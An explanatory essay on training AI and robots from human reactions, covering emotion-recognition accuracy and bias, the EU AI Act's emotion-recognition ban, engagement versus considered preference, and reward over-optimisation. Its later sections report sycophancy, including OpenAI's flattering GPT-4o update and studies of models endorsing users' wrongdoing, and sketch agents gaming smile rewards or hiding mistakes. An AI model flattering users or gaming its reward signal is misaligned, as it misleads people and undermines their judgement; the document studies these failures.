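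Even collections meant to show everyday life contain many posed expressions. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined about 380 images from each of two popular collections and judged 47% of those from AffectNet and 35% of those from RAF-DB to be posed. They looked for signs such as recognisable actors, plain backgrounds and studio lighting. They also counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed, which probably made the figures too high, because many people who are really amused smile with the mouth alone.

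Raters then choose an emotion for each image. About 40 people labelled each image in RAF-DB, according to Wang's *Faces or Models?* (2026). When raters disagree, developers can keep the most popular label or use all the votes. In a standard procedure for another collection, FERPlus, developers leave out images that most raters marked as unknown and turn the other votes into proportions, according to *SRE-FER* (2026). A robot in use will still encounter faces that are hard to read.

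A neural network learns to predict the labels by making this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ yₑ log pₑ

Here yₑ is the share of raters who chose emotion e, pₑ is the probability the network gives to that emotion, and Σ sums over all the emotions. If seven out of ten raters call a face happy and three call it surprised, the loss is smallest when the network gives 70% to happiness and 30% to surprise. The 70% is therefore a prediction of the share of raters who would call the face happy, and a designer would be wrong to treat it as the chance that the person is happy.

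### Muscles, appearances and feelings

Software can report that the corners of a person's lips have risen, that the person looks happy, or that the person feels happy. Researchers need different evidence to check each claim.

Researchers can check the software's readings of muscle movements against electrodes on the face. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* made this comparison for people who unconsciously copied another person's smile. The software's readings captured up to about 25% of the variation in the smile muscle's activity and lagged about a tenth of a second behind the electrodes. These movements were slight, so software should do better with a broad grin.

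Software that recognizes perceived emotion is judged by how well its output matches raters' labels. If raters mistake a frustrated smile for a delighted one, as viewers in Hoque and colleagues' study often did, a network that reproduces their labels perfectly will make the same mistake.

Researchers have to ask the person in a picture to check what that person felt, which they can rarely do when the picture comes from a web search. Cowen and colleagues asked people what they felt while watching videos and found that one person's facial reactions only weakly predicted the average feeling.

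### Accuracy and disagreement among raters

Published accuracy figures nearly always measure how often software matches the emotion that human raters perceived. QCS, one of the strongest recent networks, matches the raters' label for 92.5% of the test images in RAF-DB but only 67.9% of those in AffectNet. Both tests use seven categories, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

These percentages depend as much on the collection of photographs as on the network. Wang tested both versions of QCS on studio photographs of young adults posing six expressions. The version trained on AffectNet identified the expression in 92% of the photographs, and the version trained on RAF-DB in only 78%, although QCS had scored higher on RAF-DB than on AffectNet. When Wang cropped the photographs more loosely, two of the networks trained on RAF-DB stopped recognising happy faces altogether.

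Disagreement among raters limits how high a network can score. If, for example, 70% of raters would call a certain kind of face angry and 30% would call it disgusted, and each image is labeled by one randomly chosen rater, the best a network can do on average is match 70% of the labels by always answering "angry". Using more raters per image makes the majority label more predictable, but it doesn't make the minority's reading wrong.

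People also misread some posed photographs. In the set Wang used, human raters chose the intended expression for 85% of the young faces. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a finding that FaceReader, a commercial program, correctly labelled 88% of images in two standard picture sets, compared with 85% for people. It also reports that the developer claims 96% for a later version.

Agreement falls sharply when raters have more emotions to choose from. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, studied 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. For one portrait, the experts' ratings for relief were 7, 0, 0 and 3. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

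κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, pairs of experts averaged 0.20 over all 40 emotions and 0.47 over the five they agreed on most, including amusement and anger. If a robot rewarded itself when its owner looked relieved, its rewards would depend heavily on which expert's judgments it used.

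### Multimodal language models

Language models that accept images can label facial expressions without special training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 images from four standard collections. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 62% of the labels. No model exceeded 79% on RAF-DB or 51% on AffectNet, so they did clearly worse than the specialised networks.

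Most models recognised over 70% of the happy faces, and many over 80%, but almost none of the contemptuous ones. GPT-5 matched 23% of all labels because it called most faces neutral. Zhang and colleagues think it couldn't get enough information from blurry images.

A model can also score low because of the prompt. The study that introduced the 40-emotion test concluded that such models were on average hardly better than guessing, but one of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of zero on the five most reliable emotions with that prompt and 0.43 with another.

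Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven smaller models by asking about one emotion at a time ("Does this face express anger?") and recording the probability the model gave to "yes". Average kappa on the same five emotions was 0.55, compared with 0.43 when they used the models' written ratings. Every model agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. A model can learn what people in general see in a face, while each expert has personal rating habits, which could explain this result. The average of three experts' ratings predicted the fourth expert's about as well as the models did. On real photographs of posed expressions, the new method gave only small and inconsistent improvements.

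Both studies compare the models with a single set of labels for each collection, so they can't establish whether a model's answers would match those of viewers in Osaka or only those of the labellers. They also can't test whether a model detects feelings. The generated portraits don't show real people, so there are no feelings to detect.

### Errors by race and sex

In 2018, Lauren Rhue tested two commercial programs, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 official portraits of professional basketball players. She reported in The Conversation that Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average, and that Microsoft's program rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave two smiling players, one Black and one white, almost the same smile scores (48.7 and 48.1), but rated the Black player 27% angry and the white player 0.13%. Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated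 Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) found that the gap in Microsoft's program disappeared as smiles widened, while the gap in Face++ remained.

Khan and Stinson tested two newer networks for the same problem, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They ran them on photographs from FairFace, a collection labelled by apparent race, and examined the faces that the networks classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. In this group, 23% of the faces that appeared white were smiling, compared with 33% of those that appeared Black and 38% of those that appeared Southeast Asian. Another 33% of the white faces and 51% of the Black faces in the group were neutral.

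The researchers conclude that the networks are biased, but the share of negative labels given to smiling people can differ between groups even when the error rates are equal. Suppose a network gives a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and 50% of other faces in every group. If 60 out of 100 people in one group are smiling, 6 of the group's 26 negative labels (23%) will be given to smiling people. If 80 out of 100 are smiling in another group, 8 of its 18 negative labels (44%) will be. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare how often smiling people in each group receive a negative label. Unequal training data could still cause bias, and only 4% of the training images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin.

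*From Bias to Balance* (Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues, 2024) tested four multimodal models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, and found that anger was mistaken for disgust 2.1 times as often in Black women as in white women. The finding compares two groups of women, so it doesn't show whether the models read women less accurately than men.

### Errors with older faces

The evidence is stronger for age. Wang tested five networks on 2,052 photographs of 171 adults, all taken with the same lighting and background. Accuracy was 12 to 15 percentage points lower for people aged 69 to 80 than for those aged 19 to 31. Wang cites an earlier test of four commercial programs on the same photographs, in which accuracy was also lowest for older adults.

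People also found the older faces harder, but their errors had a different pattern. The table shows the change in accuracy from young to older faces, rounded to whole percentage points. For this comparison, Wang ignored the networks' "surprise" output because the human raters couldn't choose it.

| Expression | Networks trained on AffectNet | Networks trained on RAF-DB | People |
|---|---|---|---|
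| Neutral | −61 | −10 | −11 |
| Fear | 0 | −37 | −2 |
| Disgust | −1 | −31 | −13 |
| Anger | +2 | −19 | −11 |
| Sadness | −11 | −1 | −13 |
| Happiness | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| All six | −12 | −16 | −9 |

The networks trained on AffectNet misclassified 62% of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. That is a serious error for a household robot, because it will see neutral faces more often than any other expression.

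To find the source of the problem, Wang froze the rest of each network and retrained only the last layer, which turns facial features into an emotion label. Retraining on photographs of 36 older people almost eliminated the age gap, so the networks had already learned features that could distinguish older people's expressions, but the last layer was matching them poorly to emotions. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) also found that errors on older people's faces were most common for neutral, sad and angry expressions, and improved accuracy with fairly simple changes to training.

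### Faces that move differently

Facial paralysis can make one side of a smile droop or stop it from forming. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 45 patients, in which a network identified six emotions with only 24% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Training on patients' faces raised its accuracy to 67%, but it was still less accurate for severe paralysis (62%) than for mild paralysis (72%).

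Even locating the parts of the face can be difficult for software. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients* reports that some of the points its software placed on patients' faces had to be corrected by hand.

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a recogniser might take a pleased person for an indifferent one. Autistic people's expressions can differ from what non-autistic raters expect, so those raters may mislabel them. These problems differ, so the figures for paralysis can't be used to estimate the error rate for either group.

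### From a misread face to a wrong reward

Wang's figures can be used to estimate how a user's age would affect a robot's reward. Suppose a grandmother and her grandson are equally satisfied with their robot, and each smiles in 20 out of 100 moments and looks neutral in the rest. The robot gets +1 for a happy face and −1 for a sad or angry one. If it recognises every smile but misreads 62% of the grandmother's neutral moments and 7% of her grandson's as sad or angry, it earns about 20 − 50 = −30 points from her and 20 − 6 = +14 from him.

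A robot that saw her face all day could still learn which chores she likes, because the false penalties would affect every chore equally. But if it receives no reward or penalty when nobody is in view, it can raise its reward from −30 to 0 by leaving the room, so it would learn to avoid her even though she was satisfied with it.

Ignoring low-confidence readings might not help. On older faces, the confidence of the networks trained on RAF-DB differed from their accuracy by 18 to 33 points on average, compared with 10 to 20 points on young faces. The networks trained on AffectNet had more accurate confidence scores, but they were the ones that misread neutral faces.

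Calibrating the software to the individual can correct a constant error. *Deceit and facial expression in children* describes how FaceReader can adjust for people whose faces naturally look sad or angry. If the robot recorded the grandmother's resting face and measured changes from it, most of the false penalties should disappear. But a baseline recorded while she was unhappy would hide her unhappiness, as with the hotel guests.

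Wang also trained a simple classifier on how far points on each face had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph, but it was still 8 percentage points less accurate for older people than for young ones. Calibrating with a neutral photograph also can't recover information that isn't in the face, so if Parkinson's disease prevents a visible smile, the robot needs another signal.

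To learn what the grandmother's smiles mean, rather than what they look like to others, the robot would have to compare them with her reports of how she feels. She would have to make some effort, though perhaps only in the first few weeks.

### The European Union's ban at work and in education

The European Union's AI Act restricts this kind of software. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

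Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as scientific reasons for the ban. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring a feeling from a face. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the main reason for choosing these two settings is the imbalance of power, since an employee or student can't easily refuse to be watched.

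The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices and body movements. It doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text. It also doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system may check whether a pilot is tired. Software may also detect a smile, unless it uses the smile to infer an emotion.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduced non-binding guidance on the details, leaving authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes recruitment and online work. The medical exception is limited to what is strictly necessary and excludes general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property. In one of the guidelines' examples, cited by the law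 firm CMS, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the ban does not cover tracking its customers' emotions.

The hotel robot could therefore learn from guests' faces but not from the receptionist's. The ban would not normally cover a household robot, but it might when a paid carer is working in the home. Its maker might argue that a robot rewarded for smiles detects only smiles, not emotions, but that seems weak because developers usually reward smiles on the assumption that smiling people are pleased.

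Emotion-recognition systems outside the ban count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. In July 2026, the EU published amendments that postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendments did not postpone the duty to tell people when an emotion-recognition system is being used on them. The law firm Cobalt says the Act's transparency duties start on 2 August 2026, and another firm, VdA, lists organisations that use emotion recognition among those whose duties kept their original date.

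### Objections to the ban

Some critics think the ban is too narrow. Before the Act became law, the EU's two main data-protection bodies called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The scientific doubts in recital 44 support a wider ban, because a scowl is no better evidence of anger in a shop than in an office. Defenders can reply by pointing to the imbalance of power rather than the science, since an employee may lose a job over a false reading, while a customer can usually walk away.

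The medical and safety exceptions have a similar problem. Software that can't reliably tell what an employee feels is no more accurate when it's used for medical or safety purposes, and its mistakes may do more harm. The exceptions make more sense for software that has passed a separate test for its particular purpose.

Others could object that the ban goes too far. An employee who wants help noticing burnout can't get it from an employer's emotion-recognition system, even if they consent. A robot that learned from its co-workers' frustration might become easier to work with. These benefits depend on whether the readings are accurate enough to act on and whether employees can refuse without consequences.

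The ban's limits are also unclear. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. It is also uncertain how the ban applies to software that infers emotions as a side function, such as a meeting transcription program. Stiber and colleagues' robot arm used its partner's facial expressions to detect when something had gone wrong, not to infer what the partner felt. Its legality in a factory might depend on whether a court considered noticing a mistake to be an emotion.

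## Whether approval shows what people value

Even a household robot that could read its owner's feelings without error would still have to work out what she values from what she feels. People can enjoy things that harm them and hate things they are later glad to have done. Ratings and thumbs-up clicks can also fail to reflect what people value. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from these approval signals, because companies already use them to train language models.

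### Four gaps between feeling and value

Useful lessons are often unpleasant. Suppose a boy practises the violin with a robot, wincing when it points out a mistake and smiling when it praises him. He would smile more that afternoon if the robot only praised him, but correction would help him play better, and enjoy playing more, by the summer concert.

An agent that maximises reward over time could in principle accept a wince now in return for smiles months later. But if it acts once a minute and its discount factor γ is 0.99, a smile an hour later counts for 55% as much as a smile now, and a smile a day later for about half a millionth as much. With a much higher γ, applause at a concert three months away could still affect what the agent does now, but the agent would then have to work out which of its roughly 130,000 actions over those months had led to the applause.

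People sometimes want things that will never make them feel better. For example, a robot's owner whose dog has died might ask the robot whether an earlier visit to the vet would have saved the dog. The true answer is yes, which will hurt her now and whenever she remembers it, while a lie would comfort her for good. She may still want the truth, but ranking the two answers by her feelings would put the lie first, even with a perfect record of those feelings for the rest of her life.

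People also react only to what they notice. If the robot mends a lamp but leaves a loose wire inside, an owner who doesn't see the wire will smile as sincerely as they would for a safe repair. The problem gets worse as the work gets harder to check. Most people can tell whether a window is clean, but not whether a tax return is correct. An agent rewarded for approval may learn to hide its mistakes.

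Finally, one person's pleasure doesn't show how others are affected. She may love loud music at midnight while her neighbours lie awake. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists anti-social and changing preferences among the known problems with this approach. Counting the neighbours' reactions would help with the music, but if ten people were laughing at a child, their smiles would outweigh the child's wince.

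### What makes a life go well

How much these gaps matter depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, and philosophers have three main kinds of theory about that. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists think it is getting what you want, whether or not you notice. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whatever they feel about them.

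A hedonist could accept perfectly read feelings as the robot's target if the robot added them up over whole lives. She would correct the boy's wrong notes, and she would tell the lie about the dog unless the owner was likely to find out. A desire theorist would tell the truth because the dog's owner wants it. He would also count the loose wire against the robot, even if it never gave anyone a shock, because the lamp's owner wanted it to be safe. On an objective-list theory, knowing what happened to the dog could be good for its owner even if she would rather not know. Only the hedonist thinks feelings are all that matters, while the other two theories treat them as at most one good among several, or as evidence of something else.

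Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the best-known argument against hedonism. The machine gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you float in a tank believing it is all real. If only pleasure mattered, you should plug in, but many people say they wouldn't. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance doesn't prove people would be worse off inside, since they may refuse because they are attached to the life they already have or don't trust the machine.

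In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin uses the experience machine to argue that AI designers should be wary of any target that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. His basic criterion is that a life that scores well on the target should be good for the person living it. He then asks whether the human brain's reward signals would meet this criterion.

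Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's inborn tendency to treat some things as good and others as bad when learning what to value. Food and some kinds of company have positive values from the start, and injury has a negative one. People have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. The reward function is fundamental in the sense that people acquire their other values through it.

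A life full of such rewards might be quite good. It would include enough to eat, little physical suffering and, provided that only real relationships are highly rewarding, friends and family. It might also include knowledge and achievement, since some researchers argue that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. The brain generates its reward signals internally, so an electrode might produce them without the things that normally cause them, such as friends. The relationship between pleasure and reward is uncertain. People seem to learn values through several systems, which may have different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong model of human choice.

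The assumption about real relationships seems the most doubtful, because if a flattering machine can be as rewarding as a friend, a person could have a high-reward life without any friends.

### Pain felt and pain remembered

Even a hedonist has to decide which measure of pleasure and pain to use. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished *experienced utility*, how good or bad each moment feels as it happens, from *remembered utility*, how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards.

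In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and his colleagues had 32 men put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at about 14°C. The other began the same way but lasted 30 seconds longer, during which the water warmed by about one degree but was still unpleasant. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

Kahneman argued that people make such choices because they judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an invented example, the short trial is one minute of pain at 8 out of 10, and the long trial adds half a minute that averages 6 and ends at 5. The long trial has more total pain, 660 compared with 480 when the ratings are added up second by second, but it seems better because its worst and last moments average 6.5, compared with 8 for the short trial.

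Reaction signals mostly show how an experience feels at the time, while ratings given afterwards show how people remember it. Even if it read every signal perfectly, a physiotherapy robot trained on grimaces would therefore keep painful sessions short, while one trained on ratings might learn to make each session longer by adding a mildly uncomfortable minute at the end, so that patients remember it as less painful.

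The men's choice may have been reasonable, even though the longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more. People live with a memory for much longer than half a minute, and a patient who remembers a session as bearable is more likely to come back for the next one.

### Impulse and considered preference

What people want now can differ from what they want a few seconds later. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away, even while reaching for another chip. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

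They turn this into a mathematical model of someone using an online platform whose operator wants her to be happy but can observe only how long she stays. After each item, such as a video, she would still benefit from more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to her impulses and she goes straight on to the next one, whether or not she would benefit. Each item also keeps her from doing something else, which would be worth W to her.

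If she stays for as long as she benefits, the average number of items she watches is

1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first part counts the items that benefit her, and the second counts the extra ones she watches on impulse. In the invented example below, each useful item adds 2 to her total benefit, and every item, useful or not, subtracts 1.

| Version of the platform | Useful items | Extra items | Total watched | Net benefit |
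|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Better videos | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More tempting videos | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

Both changes raise the total from 11 to 19, so a company that measured only time on the platform couldn't tell them apart, even though one nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other almost eliminates it. If the videos became slightly more tempting, so that she watched more than ten extra items, the net benefit would fall below zero. A user who realised this would stop visiting. The model can therefore explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

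A robot that learned from smiles would have much the same problem as the host, since people can smile as quickly as they reach for another chip. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered preference is the real one, which isn't always right. Someone who feels guilty about every hour of rest might be better off following her impulse to lie down. The model also can't measure how often engagement and benefit diverge in practice, which takes data from real users.

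### What people click on and what they say they want

In early 2023, Twitter chose which tweets to show partly by predicting whether a user would retweet them, reply to them or linger on them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gave people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one.

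| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets slightly less. If their answers followed a bell curve, they would prefer a random tweet from the algorithm to a random new one about 52% of the time overall and 45% of the time for politics. These results are better evidence that engagement is a weak guide to what people want than that it favors what they don't want.

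For each person, Milli and colleagues also built a third list of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's list and made readers happier. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list.

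Following people's considered preferences can thus bring them closer to what they want without being fairer to their opponents. The limited pool of tweets may have contributed to this result, since the algorithm had picked about half of them and there may have been few civil ones from the other side. Milli and colleagues also measured feelings just after each tweet. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

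### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

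OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

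| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The two answers stay the same, and so does how much users like each one, but training favours flattery once feedback counts for more than a third of the total.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, although none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. The clicks had probably helped to cause the problem, so a trial that measured whether users liked the result was unlikely to reveal it.

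OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter statement about the withdrawal, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction can reflect faults that users notice later, but a user can stay satisfied for years with an answer whose faults she never discovers.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Without a version that differed only in the thumbs-up reward, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

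### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers have since run controlled experiments on how people respond to flattering advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

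They first tested 11 language models on three sets of text. In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time, if the 48-point difference in the paper's chart is in percentage points, as it seems to be. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

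KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes one of the forum cases, in which someone had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. The forum's members said this was wrong because visitors should take their rubbish home, but some models replied that hanging it on a tree was perfectly reasonable. Such an answer pleases the person asking but is worse for everyone else who uses the park.

The last two percentages are weaker evidence than the comparison on general advice, where people often endorsed the plans too and the models still did so about twice as often. According to the first version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the models could give only one of two verdicts on the forum posts, so a model that answered at random would also have sided with the writer half the time. To show a bias towards users, the researchers would also need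 to know how often the models blamed writers whom the forum had cleared. For the harmful acts, they counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the act. The median model gave 1,432 such answers to about 6,500 statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having done something that the forum had condemned, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to support or to criticise them. Participants gave most ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

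| Effect of the supportive reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +13% in the first experiment | +13% |

People also rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. An agent trained on either ratings or return visits would therefore learn to take the user's side. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

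The experiment with real conflicts compares two extremes. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as unjustified and morally unacceptable, even though they had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants must have been at least partly in the right, so the critical chatbot gave them bad advice, and a low rating from them was fair. The imagined conflicts are a better test because the critical reply matched the forum's conclusion. People still preferred the supportive reply. None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, because people tended to take neutral replies as support.

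These participants had time to think before giving their ratings, and many still described the flattering adviser as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People can't correct for flattery by reflecting on it if they mistake it for an independent opinion.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so their figures may not apply to newer models. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reported that none of the companies commented directly on the study when it came out in March 2026, but that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. In October 2026, Sandle's *Why do large language models agree with users* still described agreement with mistaken users as a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models.

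Neither report gives figures for how much the problem has changed. Running the same advice questions through current models would give a direct comparison. Even a lower score might miss subtler flattery, because Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit endorsement. A model can also please a user by helping with a bad plan without comment.

### The case for approval

Approval can still be informative. OpenAI said that the clicks were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release, before it decided to act. In the drawing experiment by Jaques and colleagues, people who deliberately compared the sketches preferred the ones that smiles had helped to improve.

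Statistical methods can also remove some of the errors in approval signals. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as whether a user copies an answer. They write the signal as

Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, and Y is 1 only if both are. Suppose people like 80 out of 100 factual answers and 80 out of 100 replies in casual conversation, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and 5% of the conversational ones. The system then records 48 copies of factual answers and 4 of conversational replies. If it treated every uncopied answer as a failure, it would conclude that the factual answers were twelve times as good. Dividing each count by its copying rate gives 80 in both cases.

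These rates are unknown, so Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate whether the user liked an answer and another to estimate whether the user would act. They tested the method on existing ratings, from which they simulated the missing clicks. The method accounts for satisfied users who stay silent, but not for users who like an answer because it flatters them, since its formula always counts a copied answer as a good one.

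Experts would also make mistakes if they decided instead. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the update, but they didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. In the study by Hallmen and colleagues, psychology experts barely agreed with one another about most of the emotions in a set of faces. An expert also knows less than the owner about some things, such as how much pain the owner will accept for a better knee. If the designer's judgement always overrode her reactions, her robot would reflect the designer's values and not hers.

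Overriding what people like can also be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with their choices for their own good. A robot that refuses to bring its owner cake treats her like a child, even if she would be healthier without it. But many ways of reducing sycophancy don't interfere with anyone's choices. If a chatbot tells a user he was wrong to leave his rubbish in the park, he can still ignore the criticism. Flattering him is arguably less respectful, since it deprives him of an opinion he asked for.

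The owner could also decide about the cake herself by telling the robot on Monday not to offer her any after nine in the evening, however disappointed she looks. The robot would then follow her considered preference instead of its designer's. But she might have a good reason to change her mind on Tuesday, when a friend comes to celebrate, and the robot would need some way to distinguish a good reason from simply wanting cake.

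## What happens when an agent optimises a reaction signal

A reaction signal can mislead an agent even before training, for example when software misreads an older face or a user enjoys flattery. Training adds another problem because the agent changes its behaviour to get more of the signal, which moves it towards cases where the signal overstates how well it is doing. A *proxy* is a quantity that designers measure in place of what matters. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy so far that what it stood for stops improving or gets worse. Smiles could therefore be a good guide to a robot's usefulness in its first week and a poor one a year later, even if its owner and camera stay the same.

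### A robot that learns to tell jokes

In an invented example, a household robot chooses among four actions. The owner laughs at its jokes but would be just as well off without them.

| Action | True value | Chance of a smile | Share of early behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging cushions | 0 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Wiping the table | 1 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Cooking dinner | 2 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Telling a joke | 0 | 0.9 | 1% |

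The policy that earns the most smiles tells jokes all the time. It gets 90 smiles per hundred actions, up from about 41 in the robot's early behaviour, but the mean value drops from 0.99 to 0, so the owner was better off with the untrained robot. A designer who checked the early behaviour would probably have thought smiles were an excellent reward, because an action's smile rate and its value had a correlation of about 0.91.

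The correlation was high because the robot hardly ever told jokes. The correlation holds for the mix of actions in the early data, and training changes that mix.

The change happens gradually. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard formula for an idealised version of training:

new share of an action ∝ old share × e^(βs)

In the example, s is the action's smile rate, and β sets how hard training pushes for smiles. The table below applies the formula to the robot. *Drift* is how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new share ÷ old share) over the new policy's actions.

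| Pressure β | Jokes | Smiles per 100 actions | Mean value | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 6 | 12% | 57 | 1.46 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 68 | 1.21 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 72% | 81 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 92% | 88 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| No limit | 100% | 90 | 0 | 4.6 |

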